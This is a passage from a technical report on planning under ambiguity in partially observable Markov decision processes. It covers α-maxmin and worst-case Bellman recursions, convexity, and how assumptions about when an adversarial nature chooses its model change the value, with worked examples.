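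The best-fitting α was usually just above one half. In this symmetrical experiment, one half means no aversion to ambiguity, so the typical subject was only mildly averse. The subjects also differed a great deal. α-maxmin explained choices better than a rule based on a single uniform distribution for 42.9 per cent of subjects, and worse for 44.8 per cent. Only 20 subjects' choices were perfectly consistent with maximising a utility function, so some of what looks like an attitude to ambiguity may be error.

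These estimates of α also assume that subjects considered every way of dividing the two thirds. Dembo and colleagues show that other assumptions fit equally well. An agent with α = 3/4 that considers every division gives the unknown state with the lower payoff a weight of 3/4 × 2/3 = 1/2, and the other unknown state a weight of 1/6. A maxmin agent that believes each unknown state has a probability between 1/6 and 1/2 uses the same weights. The two agents therefore make identical choices, even though the first is less pessimistic and considers more divisions possible.

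Likewise, in the example with two sensors, an agent with α = 0.7 that considers both sensors possible assigns every policy and both tickets the same values as a maxmin agent that believes the probability of having the better sensor is between 0.3 and 0.7.

An analyst can tell such agents apart by asking which comparisons they consider beyond dispute, since choices alone do not reveal this. Frick, Iijima and Le Yaouanq (2020), in *Objective Rationality Foundations for (Dynamic) α-MEU*, add these judgements to the basic α-maxmin model as a second ranking and show that the two rankings together determine the parameters uniquely. In the sensor example, the α-maxmin agent would consider a comparison beyond dispute only if it held for both sensors, while the maxmin agent would need it to hold only for probabilities between 0.3 and 0.7.

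The smooth model represents belief and attitude to ambiguity separately, but this does not make them easier to measure. Dembo and colleagues did not test the model because its ambiguity parameter and the scale of utility enter only as a product, so the data cannot separate them without a further convention. If ambiguity aversion is very strong, even the form of the criterion is hard to identify, because smooth preferences become practically the same as maxmin preferences (*Eliciting ambiguity with mixing bets*, 2019).

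An agent may also have no stable attitude to ambiguity to measure. *Implicit Smooth Ambiguity* cites an experiment by Baillon and Placido, who found that people generally become less averse to ambiguity as they become better off. *Utility-Level-Dependent Ambiguity* (2026) lets the weight an agent gives to events vary with its utility. But a change in that weight does not show whether the agent has become less pessimistic or perceives less ambiguity.

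Unlike an experimenter, an engineer who builds the ambiguity set knows what it is, so α has a definite meaning, but only relative to that set. For the sensor with 150 correct signals out of 200, suppose an agent with α = 0.38 must either wait for a lead of three or walk away. With the 95 per cent interval, waiting is worth about 0.2, so the agent waits. With the 99 per cent interval, which runs from 0.67 to 0.83, waiting is worth about −0.4, so the agent walks away, even though the data and α are the same.

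## The α-maxmin Bellman recursion

Ranking three policies by α-maxmin takes a few lines of arithmetic, but even a small POMDP has too many policies to list. The ordinary Bellman equation avoids listing them by working backwards one step at a time. Saghafian's ambiguous POMDP does the same for α-maxmin, applying the criterion at every step instead of once to the whole policy. This makes planning manageable, but it also causes the method's main difficulty.

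### The model and the recursion

An ambiguous POMDP is a tuple $(\alpha,\beta,\mathcal S,\mathcal O,\mathcal A,\mathcal G,\mathcal P,\mathcal R)$, where $\alpha$ is the pessimism level and $\beta$ is the discount factor. The agent knows the states $\mathcal S$, observations $\mathcal O$, actions $\mathcal A$ and rewards $\mathcal G$. $\mathcal P$ is a set of possible transition probabilities, and $\mathcal R$ is a set of possible observation probabilities. Saghafian pairs every member of $\mathcal P$ with every member of $\mathcal R$ to get a finite set $\mathcal M$ of models. For example, if four studies each supply one table of each kind, $\mathcal M$ has sixteen members, twelve of which combine tables from different studies. The agent knows only that the true model is in $\mathcal M$.

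Let $V_{t-1}(b)$ be the value of belief $b$ with $t-1$ steps to go. If the agent takes action $a$ and nature uses model $m$, the expected future value is

$$h_{t-1}(b,a,m)=\sum_o \Pr(o\mid b,a,m)\,V_{t-1}\big(b_m^{a,o}\big)$$

where $b_m^{a,o}$ is the new belief according to model $m$'s own filter. Saghafian calls this the reward-to-go. The agent computes it for every model and keeps only the lowest and the highest results:

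$$V_t(b)=\max_a\Big\{\sum_s b(s)R(s,a)+\beta\Big[\alpha\min_{m\in\mathcal M}h_{t-1}(b,a,m)+(1-\alpha)\max_{m\in\mathcal M}h_{t-1}(b,a,m)\Big]\Big\}$$

The worst and best models can change with the belief, the action and the number of steps left. With a single model, the recursion is the ordinary Bellman equation, and at α = 1 it becomes pure worst-case planning. Saghafian prefers this criterion to the smooth ambiguity model partly because it uses only two of the models' values, which saves computation. The saving is limited, since the agent still has to evaluate every model to find those two.

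Suppose that in the two-door example the agent's belief in the left door is 0.85, it can listen once more, and there is no discounting. If the next signal points left, the agent will open the left door, and otherwise it will walk away. With the better sensor, it opens the right door with probability 0.85 × 0.85 = 0.7225 and the wrong one with probability 0.15 × 0.15 = 0.0225. The reward-to-go is 7.225 − 2.25 = 4.975. With the weaker sensor, the probabilities are 0.5525 and 0.0525, and the reward-to-go is 5.525 − 5.25 = 0.275. Listening is therefore worth

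$$-1+0.275\,\alpha+4.975\,(1-\alpha)=3.975-4.7\,\alpha$$

Walking away is worth 0 and opening the left door immediately is worth −6.5, so the agent listens only if α is below about 0.846.

The recursion takes the minimum and maximum separately at each step, so nature may use one sensor for the first signal and the other for the second. Saghafian notes that this resembles the rectangularity assumption in the literature on worst-case planning. It is better suited to a sensor whose quality varies unpredictably than to one with a fixed but unknown accuracy. *Multi-Environment POMDPs* (2025), which studies the worst case over a finite list of POMDPs, similarly argues that the assumptions of existing robust methods, including rectangularity, do not fit its problem.

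Over an infinite horizon, the recursion is a contraction, like the ordinary Bellman recursion. Suppose two candidate value functions never differ by more than $d$. For any one model, the reward-to-go is an average of values at the next beliefs, so replacing one function with the other changes it by at most $d$. The minimum and maximum across models then also change by at most $d$, as does a weighted average of the two. Discounting reduces this bound to $\beta d$, and choosing the best action cannot increase it.

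Each round of the recursion therefore multiplies the distance between the two functions by at most $\beta$, so the recursion is a contraction if $\beta$ is below 1. Exactly one value function $V_\infty$ then satisfies the infinite-horizon equation, and the finite-horizon values converge to it uniformly over beliefs. At $\beta=0.9$, 44 rounds remove at least 99 per cent of the initial error.

### Why the value function may not be convex

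Exact POMDP algorithms represent the value function as the maximum of finitely many linear functions, and such a maximum is always convex. Under ambiguity, the value function may not be convex. For a fixed model, the reward-to-go is convex in the belief whenever the next value function is. The best-case term is a maximum of these convex functions, so it is convex too. But the recursion contains a minimum whenever α is above 0, and a minimum of convex functions need not be convex.

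A variant of the two-door example shows the effect. Suppose the agent has one of two detectors and can use it once, for the usual cost of 1. If the prize is behind the left door, the left detector reports "left" with probability one half. Otherwise it reports nothing. The right detector does the same for the right door. Reports are never wrong, so after a report the agent opens that door and gets 10. If there is no report, an agent whose initial belief was in the middle range walks away. For such beliefs, if $b$ is the probability that the prize is behind the left door, the reward-to-go is $5b$ with the left detector and $5(1-b)$ with the right one.

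At α = 1 and an even belief, both detectors give 2.5, so using the detector is worth 1.5. If a free hint first moves the agent's belief to 0.25 or 0.75, with equal probability, the worse detector in either case is the one that watches the less likely door, and using it is worth only 0.25. The hint therefore lowers the agent's expected value from 1.5 to 0.25. In an ordinary POMDP, the value function is convex in the belief, so free information never lowers the expected value. In this example, convexity fails for every α above one half.

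Saghafian's example has three states, which can stand for low, medium and high unemployment. A monetary authority receives one of three imperfect signals and chooses one of three inflation targets. The example uses three models, with α = 0.95 and β = 0.9. With three steps left, the value function is visibly nonconvex over the triangle of possible beliefs.

With one step to go, the problem is small enough to check by hand. The terminal reward is 1.1 in the medium state and 1.0 in the others, so the models matter only through the probability that unemployment will be medium. Under the low inflation target, the probabilities are:

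| Model | From low | From medium | From high |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.3 |
| 2 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.1 |
| 3 | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.4 |

The immediate reward for the low target is 1.5, 1.8 or 1.6, depending on the current state. Consider an authority that has ruled out low unemployment. If it gives medium unemployment a probability of 0.2, model 2 is the worst, and the value is 2.559. If it is certain of medium unemployment, model 3 is the worst, and the value is 2.737. The average of these is 2.648. Halfway between the two beliefs, at a probability of 0.6, the value is 2.656. A convex function could not be higher there than the average. (The low target is the best action at all three beliefs.)

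The pessimism level also affects which target the authority chooses. In a 2015 draft, Saghafian plots the best action with three steps to go at 36 beliefs spread over the triangle. The low target is best at 23 of these beliefs when α = 0, 27 when α = 0.5, 29 when α = 0.8 and 32 when α = 1. At α = 1, the authority chooses another target only when it is fairly confident that unemployment is low.

### A worst model that does not depend on the belief

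The value function is convex again if the ambiguity set has what Saghafian calls a belief-independent worst-case member, meaning that for a given action, pessimism level and number of steps left, the same model is the worst at every belief. The minimum is then the reward-to-go of one known model, which is convex. The maximum was already convex, so Saghafian places no condition on the best model. Any weighted average of the two is also convex. The value function is again the maximum of finitely many linear functions, so the agent can use ordinary POMDP algorithms with modest changes.

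His version of a job-matching problem from labour economics meets this requirement. A worker does not know how good he is at his current task and learns from a series of successes and failures. In each period, he can stay or switch to a new task. Only switching involves ambiguity, which concerns how his ability is distributed across new tasks. If he switches, his belief about the old task no longer matters, so the worst distribution for him is the same whatever that belief was.

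A more general argument uses David Blackwell's ordering of information. A sensor is less informative than another if someone could imitate it by adding noise to the other's readings, which economists call garbling. In the two-door example, reversing the better sensor's signal with probability 2/7 reproduces the weaker sensor exactly. More information cannot reduce the expected value of a convex function of the belief, so the weaker sensor always has the lower reward-to-go. The value function in that example is therefore convex at every pessimism level.

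Saghafian states the condition in terms of the matrix product $P_mR_m$, whose entries give the probability of each observation from each current state. Model $m^*$ is less informative than $m$ under an action if there is a matrix of garbling probabilities $Q$ with

$$P_{m^*}R_{m^*}=P_mR_m\,Q$$

If one model is less informative than all the others under each action, he concludes, it is the worst model at every belief.

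As stated, this result is too general, because models with different transition probabilities can have the same product. Suppose the signals in the unemployment example were pure noise. The products would be identical for all the models, so each model would count as less informative than the others. But the calculation with one step to go didn't use the signals, and the worst model in it still changed with the belief. The conclusion holds if the models share transition probabilities and the worst sensor is a garbled version of each of the others, as in the two-door example.

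If no model is always the worst, Saghafian suggests adding a fictitious one and treating the enlarged problem as an approximation. With the two detectors, the fictitious model can be a sensor that points to the correct door two thirds of the time, since its signal is a garbled version of both detectors' signals. But adding it makes the agent more pessimistic. At an even belief, the fictitious sensor has a reward-to-go of 0. Using the real detector was worth 1.5 at every α, but in the enlarged problem it is worth 1.5 − 2.5α, so the agent stops using it once α passes 0.6.

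### Monotonicity and the replacement of machines

The value never rises with α, because a higher α moves weight from the best case to the worst. A second monotonicity result concerns the belief and requires ordering states and beliefs. Suppose the terminal reward and the immediate reward of every action never fall as the state number rises. In the likelihood-ratio order, one belief is higher than another if the ratio of the probability it assigns to a state to the probability the other assigns to that state never falls as the state number rises.

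Suppose also that, in every model, a better current state shifts the distribution of the next state upwards in this order, and a better next state does the same for the observation. Saghafian calls this total positivity of order 2. He proves that a higher belief then never has a lower value, whatever the pessimism level and whether the horizon is finite or infinite. Monotonicity is easier to preserve under ambiguity than convexity because the proof does not need a single worst model. Each model's reward-to-go rises with the belief, so the minimum and maximum over models rise too.

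This result can be used to decide when to replace a machine. Engineers seldom know exactly how fast a machine deteriorates, and they see its output instead of its condition. At each step, the agent either replaces the machine or keeps it running. Replacement leads to a particular state, which may differ between models. The main extra assumption is that keeping the machine becomes more attractive, relative to replacing it, as its condition improves.

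The best policy then has a control limit, meaning that an agent that keeps the machine at one belief also keeps it at every higher belief. If one model is always the worst, the set of beliefs at which the agent replaces the machine is also convex. This greatly narrows the search, because the agent only needs to find the boundary between the two actions. Saghafian approximates the boundary by a straight line or flat surface. The agent keeps the machine if a weighted sum of the state probabilities exceeds 1, with the largest weight on the best state, and can choose the weights by simulation.

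In an example with three states, three models and α = 0.4, the best straight line is close to the true boundary. The example appears to reuse the transitions from the unemployment problem, which violate the ordering condition, so a clear threshold can occur even where the theorem does not guarantee one.

In *Ambiguous Dynamic Treatment Regimes*, Saghafian (2023) extends the framework to medical treatment decisions in which unobserved factors influence the data. He treats these factors as the hidden state and considers a set of possible causal models. His motivating case is transplant patients at the Mayo Clinic who developed diabetes after their operations.

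### Which model updates the belief?

The recursion assigns an action to every belief, but the agent must know its current belief to use it. If the agent starts with even odds and the first signal points left, its belief in the left door should be 0.85 with the better sensor and 0.65 with the weaker one. The one-step calculation above assumed the belief was 0.85.

The main text of Saghafian's paper defines a filter for each model but does not specify which one the agent uses while it acts. (The online appendices contain the proofs and a discussion of dynamic consistency.) His comparison with a stochastic game shows that the recursion assumes the agent sees its new belief. In the game, a coin lands heads with probability α after the agent acts. An adversary chooses the model if the coin lands heads, and an ally chooses it if the coin lands tails. The new belief depends on the chosen model and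 becomes the state of the game, which both players see. In the two-door example, an agent that saw its new belief would know which sensor had produced the signal.

An agent without this information can do much worse than the recursion predicts. Suppose it starts with a belief of 0.5, can listen twice, and has α = 0.4. If the better sensor produces the first signal, the new belief is 0.85, and continuing is worth 3.975 − 4.7 × 0.4 = 2.095 by the earlier formula. If the weaker sensor produces it, the new belief is 0.65, and the agent does best to walk away for 0. Under the recursion, listening is therefore worth −1 + 0.6 × 2.095, or about 0.26, which is better than leaving at once.

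But when the agent hears a signal, it cannot tell which case it is in. If it updates with the better sensor's accuracy, it listens again and opens a door when the two signals agree. This policy is worth 2.975 if the sensor is the better one throughout and −10.025 if it is the weaker one, so its α-maxmin value is about −2.23. If the agent instead updates with the weaker sensor's accuracy, it leaves after the first signal, which is worth −1 in either case. Both policies are worse than leaving at the start, and no other plan that begins by listening has an α-maxmin value above −1.

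This gap arises partly because the game tosses the coin again for every signal, whereas the policy's α-maxmin value assumes one sensor throughout. Suppose each signal independently comes from the weaker sensor with probability 0.4 and from the better one otherwise, and the agent does not see which. Opening a door after two agreeing signals is then worth about −1.36. This is still far below 0.26, and the remaining difference comes from assuming that the agent can see which sensor it has just used.

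A solution to the recursion is therefore an incomplete policy. Two engineers can solve the same ambiguous POMDP, obtain the same action for every belief, and still build agents that behave differently because they chose different filters. The agent can avoid choosing a filter by keeping one belief for each model, but the recursion then has to change because a single belief is no longer a sufficient state for planning. Saghafian's bound on the policy's loss does, however, allow for an agent whose belief differs from the one the true model would give.

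The difficulty disappears when all the models agree on the next belief. In the job-matching problem, for example, they agree as long as the worker stays in his current task. But when he switches, his new belief should be the distribution of ability across new tasks, which he does not know. In the numerical example of machine replacement, a newly replaced machine starts in the lowest state under one model and in the middle state under the other two, so the agent does not know the machine's condition even after replacing it.

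Saghafian discusses a different problem, dynamic consistency, more directly. He acknowledges that ambiguity can make an agent abandon a plan it preferred at the start, but does not consider this of first-order importance for his aim of finding behaviourally meaningful policies that deal effectively with ambiguity. He suggests that an agent that needs consistency either restrict α to certain values, such as 0, 1 and some ranges that include them, or adjust it over time. Neither remedy determines which filter the agent should use. In a paper on the worst-case version of the problem, Rasouli and Saghafian relate dynamic consistency to rectangularity, under which nature's earlier choices do not restrict its later ones.

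### Planning with belief functions

If the agent sees the state, it needs no filter, and only the transition probabilities remain ambiguous. Beard, Butts and Gu (2023), in *Feeling Optimistic?*, study this case for an agent that plans with a simulator and has time for only a few samples. They value a state $s$ at

$$V(s)=\max_a\big[(1-\alpha)\,\underline{\mathbb E}(s,a)+\alpha\,\overline{\mathbb E}(s,a)\big]$$

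where $\underline{\mathbb E}$ and $\overline{\mathbb E}$ are the lowest and highest expected values over the possible transition models. Here α measures optimism, the reverse of Saghafian's convention. (Their printed pseudocode puts α on the lowest value instead, but the equation, the text and the experiments all treat α as optimism.)

The equation resembles Saghafian's recursion but differs from it over several steps. Beard and colleagues compute the lowest value from the lowest values at the next states and the highest value from the highest ones, and mix the two only to choose an action. Saghafian mixes them at each step and uses the mixture in the next calculation. With three uncertain steps, no more choices to make, and α = 1/2, Saghafian's recursion gives a weight of 1/8 to the case in which the worst model applies at every step, while Beard and colleagues' recursion gives it 1/2. Their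 recursion therefore stays closer to the α-maxmin criterion for whole policies.

The set of transition models comes from a Dempster–Shafer mass function. The user chooses an accuracy $\epsilon$, and the planner allows each outcome's probability to differ from its sampled frequency by up to $\epsilon/2$. It assigns each outcome a mass equal to its lower limit and spreads the remaining mass over sets of two or more outcomes. It then estimates the doubt $\delta$ about these limits from the number of samples, multiplies all the masses by $1-\delta$, and assigns $\delta$ to the set of everything that could happen, including the best and worst possible values.

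For example, suppose two outcomes worth 10 and 0 each occur in half the samples, and $\epsilon=0.2$. Each outcome gets a mass of 0.4, and the set containing both gets 0.2. With $\delta=0.3$, these masses become 0.28, 0.28 and 0.14, and the set of all possible outcomes gets 0.3. If all values lie between −20 and 20, the lowest expected value is 2.8 − 6 = −3.2, and the highest is 2.8 + 1.4 + 6 = 10.2. An action with few samples has a wide range of expected values, so an optimistic agent tends to favour such actions and a pessimistic one avoids them.

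Beard and colleagues test their planner by steering a simulated sailing boat with a damaged rudder across a 40 × 40 grid. The wind in each cell can change direction at every step, and reefs lie along the boundary. The experiments compare the planner with UCT, a standard tree search that ignores ambiguity, and with GBOP, a robust planner that uses confidence intervals. There are 500 trials with random starts and goals, and each planner gets 500 simulator samples per decision.

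The fully pessimistic version of their planner almost always avoids the reefs but earns less reward than UCT. With moderate optimism, the planner earns up to about 10 per cent more than UCT but spends somewhat more time in the reefs. With full optimism, it takes unnecessary risks and its reward falls again. GBOP often gets stuck in the reefs, although it was designed to be robust. Beard and colleagues suggest that its confidence intervals provide little information when almost every transition leads to a state it has never seen, but they do not test this explanation separately.

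These results support an intermediate level of optimism in one simulated environment, and the method has no formal guarantees. The ambiguity is also mild, because the simulator is correct and more samples would remove the agent's uncertainty about the transitions. If the simulator were wrong, more samples from it would not remove that uncertainty.

Belief functions also require much more computation as the number of outcomes grows, because $n$ outcomes have $2^n$ subsets. Beard and colleagues limit each action to 12 outcomes in the calculation.

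### Replacing averages with minimum and maximum

Sabbadin (1999) removes probabilities from the problem. His possibilistic POMDP needs only an ordered scale, such as one running from "impossible" through "barely possible" to "fully possible". The agent uses the same scale to rate how satisfactory each state is. Its belief state $\beta$ gives each hidden state a degree of possibility instead of a probability, and at least one state must be fully possible.

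The pessimistic value of an uncertain prospect is

$$\min_x\max\{n(\pi(x)),\,\mu(x)\}$$

where $\pi(x)$ is the possibility of outcome $x$, $\mu(x)$ is how satisfactory it is, and $n$ turns the scale upside down. A bad outcome pulls the value down only as far as it is possible. If failure has possibility 0.2 on a scale from 0 to 1, the value can fall no lower than 0.8 on its account. The Bellman equation has the same form:

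$$u_t(\beta)=\max_a\min\Big\{\mu(\beta),\ \min_o\max\big\{n(\beta_a(o)),\,u_{t+1}(\beta_a^o)\big\}\Big\}$$

Here $t$ counts forward in time, $\mu(\beta)$ is the pessimistic value of the current belief, $\beta_a(o)$ is the possibility of observing $o$ after action $a$, and $\beta_a^o$ is the belief after that observation. Sabbadin also describes an optimistic criterion, which swaps minimum and maximum. But the agent cannot use α to take a weighted average of the pessimistic and optimistic values, because averages are not defined on a scale that only ranks values.

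The main advantage is that the set of beliefs is finite. With $|L|$ levels on the scale and $|S|$ states, there are at most $|L|^{|S|}$ possibilistic beliefs, so the agent can in principle compute the value of each exactly. This bound grows exponentially with the number of states, and ten states with five levels allow almost ten million beliefs. Often the agent can reach only a few of them. In Sabbadin's example, a robot that senses only the walls around it must find one corner of a small room. It starts with no idea where it is, and only eight beliefs can arise. After four rounds of the recursion, the values settle at 1 if the robot knows it is in the target corner and 0.8 otherwise.

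The method discards a good deal of information in return. Suppose that in the two-door example a correct signal has possibility 1 and a wrong one 0.2. Finding the prize has satisfaction 1, walking away 0.5 and opening the wrong door 0. Sabbadin updates on observations with a rule based on the minimum, one of several in possibility theory. After one signal favoring the left door, that door has possibility 1 and the right door 0.2. Opening the left door then has a pessimistic value of 0.8, so the agent prefers it to walking away.

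A second signal to the left changes nothing, because the possibility of two wrong signals is the minimum of 0.2 and 0.2. Ten more would not change anything either, and a single signal to the right would then return the agent to complete ignorance. If a wrong signal has possibility 0.6 instead, opening is worth only 0.4 however many signals agree, so the agent always walks away, whereas with probabilities even a weak sensor eventually produces strong evidence. The possibilistic agent also cannot weigh the cost of another signal against a better chance of the prize, because it cannot add up costs on an ordered scale. The approach suits problems in which the agent can rank outcomes but has no usable numbers, and can tell where it is from a few reliable observations.

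## Worst-case planning and what nature may do

At α = 1, the α-weighted recursion becomes pure worst-case planning, in which the agent maximises the lowest expected reward that nature can force on it. A POMDP with this objective is called a robust POMDP. Its main attraction is that the agent's expected reward is guaranteed to be at least the computed value, whichever model in the ambiguity set is true. But the size of the guarantee, and sometimes the best policy, depends on whether nature can change the model halfway through and whether it sees the agent's action before it chooses.

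### A recursion that stays convex

Osogami (2015), in *Robust partially observable Markov decision process*, gives nature a separate set of options for each state and action. If the agent takes action $a$ in state $s$, nature picks the joint probabilities $p(s',o\mid s)$ of the next state and observation from a convex set $\mathcal P^a_s$. With $t$ steps to go, the value is

$$V_t(b)=\max_a\min_{p\in\mathcal P^a}\Big[\sum_s b(s)R(s,a)+\gamma\sum_o \Pr(o\mid b,a,p)\,V_{t-1}\big(b_p^{a,o}\big)\Big]$$

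A minimum of convex functions need not be convex, which is what went wrong in the ambiguous POMDP. Osogami proves that here the value function is convex anyway. Suppose $V_{t-1}$ is the maximum of a set $\Lambda$ of linear functions, each given by its values $\alpha(s)$. Multiplying the value of the next belief by the probability of the observation cancels the denominator in Bayes' rule, so observation $o$ contributes

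$$\max_{\alpha\in\Lambda}\sum_s b(s)\sum_{s'}p(s',o\mid s)\,\alpha(s')$$

In this form nature picks $p$ first, and the agent then picks a function $\alpha_o$ for each observation. A minimax theorem lets the agent pick first without changing the value, provided that nature's set is convex and the agent may mix functions. Once the agent has picked, nature can minimise separately for each hidden state. The value of action $a$ is therefore

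$$\max_{(\alpha_o)}\sum_s b(s)\Big[R(s,a)+\gamma\min_{p(\cdot\mid s)\in\mathcal P^a_s}\sum_{s',o}p(s',o\mid s)\,\alpha_o(s')\Big]$$

The expression in brackets does not contain $b$, so the whole expression is a maximum of linear functions of the belief. It is therefore convex, and taking the best action keeps it convex. With discounting, the recursion is also a contraction, so the values converge as the horizon grows. Unlike in ordinary POMDPs, the value function need not be piecewise linear, and $\Lambda$ is generally infinite.

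The proof needs nature's sets to be convex and its choices for different states to be independent. Saghafian's ambiguous POMDP has neither property, because nature picks one model from a finite list and that model applies to every state. In the example where each of two detectors watches one door, letting nature mix the detectors does not restore convexity, because one of the pure detectors is still the worst.

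If nature can choose independently in each state, the value function is convex again, but only because nature has become much stronger. It can use the right-hand detector when the prize is on the left and the left-hand detector when the prize is on the right, so no report ever comes. At an even belief, using the detector was worth 1.5, but now the agent should walk away for 0.

The same argument applies to the worst-case part of the α-weighted recursion, and the best-case part was already convex. The recursion's value function is therefore convex at every pessimism level under Osogami's two assumptions.

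### When nature may change its choice

*Imprecise Probabilities Meet Partial Observability* (Bovy, Suilen and colleagues, 2024) uses "stickiness" to mean how long nature's choices last. With full stickiness, nature sets all the unknown probabilities at the start and keeps them, while with zero stickiness it may choose again at every step. Between these extremes, a rule determines when each parameter becomes fixed, and the rule can depend on what nature observes and on the agent's action.

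Papers on robust planning often use "rectangular" in a narrower sense than this report has so far. In that sense, an ambiguity set is rectangular if the probabilities for one state and action do not restrict those for another. This definition does not settle whether nature may change a probability when the agent returns to the same state, so that is a separate assumption.

For rectangular problems with visible states, that second assumption makes no difference. Garud Iyengar proved in 2005 that the fixed and changing versions have the same value, over a finite horizon or with discounting. An agent that sees the state can act on the state alone. If it does the same thing each time it returns to a state, the probabilities that hurt it most on the first visit also hurt it most on the second, so nature gains nothing by changing them.

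When the state is hidden, the agent acts on its history. It can reach the same state after different histories and act differently each time, so if nature may change its choice of probabilities, it can tailor them to the history.

Bovy and colleagues prove that this matters with a small example. The agent first sees a white or a black signal, with equal probability. After white, the hidden state is A with probability 0.9 and B with probability 0.1. After black, it is certainly B. The system then moves to a further state that the agent cannot see, and the agent chooses action $a$ or $b$:

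- From A, with probability $p$, action $a$ earns 200 and $b$ earns nothing. Otherwise $b$ earns 100 and $a$ earns nothing.
- From B, with probability $q$, action $b$ earns 200 and $a$ earns nothing. Otherwise $a$ earns 100 and $b$ earns nothing.

Nature can set $p$ and $q$ anywhere between 0.1 and 0.9. The contributions to the agent's expected reward, including the one-half chance of each signal, are:

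| | Action $a$ | Action $b$ |
|---|---|---|
| After white | $5+90p-5q$ | $45-45p+10q$ |
| After black | $50-50q$ | $100q$ |

Suppose first that nature may use a different $q$ after each signal. The two rows are then separate problems. After black, the agent takes $a$ with probability 2/3, which earns 33⅓ whatever $q$ is. After white, it takes $a$ with probability 1/3. The terms in $p$ cancel and leave $31⅔+5q$, so nature sets $q$ to 0.1 and the agent gets 32⅙. The total is 65½.

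Now suppose that nature must use the same $q$ after both signals. After white the agent behaves as before, but after black it takes $a$ with probability 7/10, which earns $35-5q$. Lowering $q$ now raises the payoff after black by exactly as much as it lowers the payoff after white, so the total is 66⅔ whatever nature does. The agent cannot guarantee more, because nature can hold it to 66⅔ by setting both parameters to 1/3.

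If the agent plans for a fixed $q$ but nature can change it, nature uses 0.1 after white and 0.9 after black, and the agent's guarantee falls to 62⅔. If the agent plans for a changing $q$ but it is fixed, the agent still gets at least 65½. In general, a guarantee against a changing nature also covers a fixed one, because a nature that may change its choice may also keep it.

Rules between full and zero stickiness can give intermediate values. In a longer version of the example, the agent's value is about 74.03 with full stickiness and 70.85 with zero stickiness. It is 71.90 under a rule that fixes a parameter once it might have affected what happened, given what nature knows.

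### Who moves first

The order of play can make a much larger difference. In another example from Bovy and colleagues, action $a$ earns 300 with probability $p$ and action $b$ earns 300 with probability $1-p$, where $p$ is again between 0.1 and 0.9. If nature sees the action before choosing, it sets $p$ to 0.1 against $a$ and to 0.9 against $b$, so the agent gets 30 on average. If nature must choose first, the agent can choose between the actions with a fair coin and average 150 whatever $p$ is.

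Nothing is hidden in this example, and the whole gain comes from randomising. An agent that always takes $a$ gets 30 under either order, because nature can prepare for a predictable choice.

The order matters here because one parameter governs both actions. If each action had its own parameters and nature could choose them again at every step, nature could choose an unfavourable value for each action in advance, and seeing the agent's action would not help it. Bovy and colleagues show that the order can still matter when the actions have separate parameters but nature's choices are permanent.

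### The game behind the problem

These assumptions are easier to compare once the robust POMDP is written as a partially observable stochastic game, in which two players may each see only part of the state. Bovy and colleagues give a general translation into this form.

At the agent's turn, the game's state is the hidden state plus a list of the parameters already fixed. The agent picks an action and receives the reward. Nature then picks parameters that agree with the list. The hidden state changes according to these parameters, any that the stickiness rule fixes are added to the list, and the agent moves again. Policies in the robust POMDP correspond one to one with policies in the game, and corresponding pairs have equal values.

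The game has finitely many states with zero stickiness, where the list stays empty, but infinitely many with full stickiness, because each of nature's possible first choices leads to its own continuation. The two versions are different games, though their equations may look alike.

The translation also lets Bovy and colleagues prove that an optimal worst-case policy exists when the horizon is finite. They show that the game has a Nash equilibrium, a pair of policies where neither player can gain by changing only its own. Standard existence theorems don't apply directly because nature chooses from a continuum, but the game has enough convex structure for a more specialised theorem. Whether an optimal worst-case policy exists in general for discounted problems with an infinite horizon is an open question, and convergence results such as Osogami's cover only special cases.

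Bovy and colleagues also sort earlier papers by their assumptions, many of which were implicit. Osogami lets nature choose again at every step after seeing the agent's action, as do Chamie and Mostafa (2018) and Nakao, Jiang and Shen (2021). Suilen and colleagues (2020) and Cubuktepe and colleagues (2021) have nature choose once, before the agent moves. Saghafian mixes the two assumptions by defining his ambiguous POMDP with one fixed but unknown model and then solving it with a recursion in which nature can switch models. Two of these methods may therefore apply to different problems, in which case their computed values are not directly comparable.

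### Planning against a changing nature

Exact value iteration is impractical for robust POMDPs because the set of linear functions is generally infinite. Osogami's robust point-based value iteration keeps one function for each belief in a chosen finite set. For each of these beliefs and each action, it solves an optimisation problem to find the probabilities that minimise the value of the agent's best continuation. The problem is a linear program if linear inequalities define nature's sets. The algorithm then uses those probabilities to compute a linear function for each action, and keeps the function for the best action.

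Osogami combines this update with heuristic search value iteration, a standard POMDP method that keeps lower and upper bounds on the value function and explores beliefs where the gap between them is large. Any model in the ambiguity set gives a valid initial upper bound, because nature's worst choice can only lower the value. For the lower bound, he computes the worst-case value of always taking the same action from each known state and interpolates between these values.

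His test problem is Heaven and Hell, in which an agent has to reach one of two places without knowing which is the good one. It can take a detour to a sign, which is wrong with a nominal probability of 0.1 but may be wrong more often. The detour is worthwhile only if the sign is informative enough. Robust heuristic search found a policy for this problem in 24 seconds.

The update can produce a lower bound that is too high when several continuations tie, as in the example with the white and black signals. After white, nature's worst choice, $p\approx0.307$ and $q=0.1$, makes $a$ and $b$ equally good. Osogami's procedure builds the new linear function from a single continuation. If it uses $a$, the function has the value 90 in state B, where the agent can guarantee only 66⅔. Mixing the two continuations, with weight 1/3 on $a$, lowers the value in B to 43⅓ and leaves the value at the original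 belief unchanged. The convexity proof allows such mixtures, but the point-based update as printed does not use them.

A similar difficulty affects the agent's behaviour. Osogami has the agent update its belief by Bayes' rule, using nature's worst-case probabilities, and then take the best action for that belief. This specifies which filter to use, which Saghafian's recursion did not. In the example, however, the updated belief makes the agent indifferent between $a$ and $b$. If the agent breaks the tie by always taking the same action after a given signal, nature can exploit this, and the guarantee falls from 65½ to between 10½ and 19½, depending on which actions the agent takes.

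The agent can avoid this by following the plan that corresponds to the linear function, including its random choices. It then needs no belief after the start, because the plan guarantees $\alpha(s)$ from each state $s$, whatever nature chooses.

Nature is weaker in Nakao, Jiang and Shen's distributionally robust POMDP. It picks a distribution over the unknown probabilities, subject to constraints on the distribution's moments, such as its mean. Bovy and colleagues note that the agent in this model can also observe nature's earlier choices.

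A constraint on the mean can change the decision in the two-door example. If nature can pick any accuracy between 0.65 and 0.85 for each signal, it always picks 0.65 and the agent walks away. If instead the accuracy must average 0.75 and the agent learns each signal's accuracy afterwards, varying the accuracy can only help the agent, because the value of the next signal is a convex function of its accuracy. Nature therefore does best to keep the accuracy at 0.75, and the agent should wait for a lead of four, which gives a value of 0.85.

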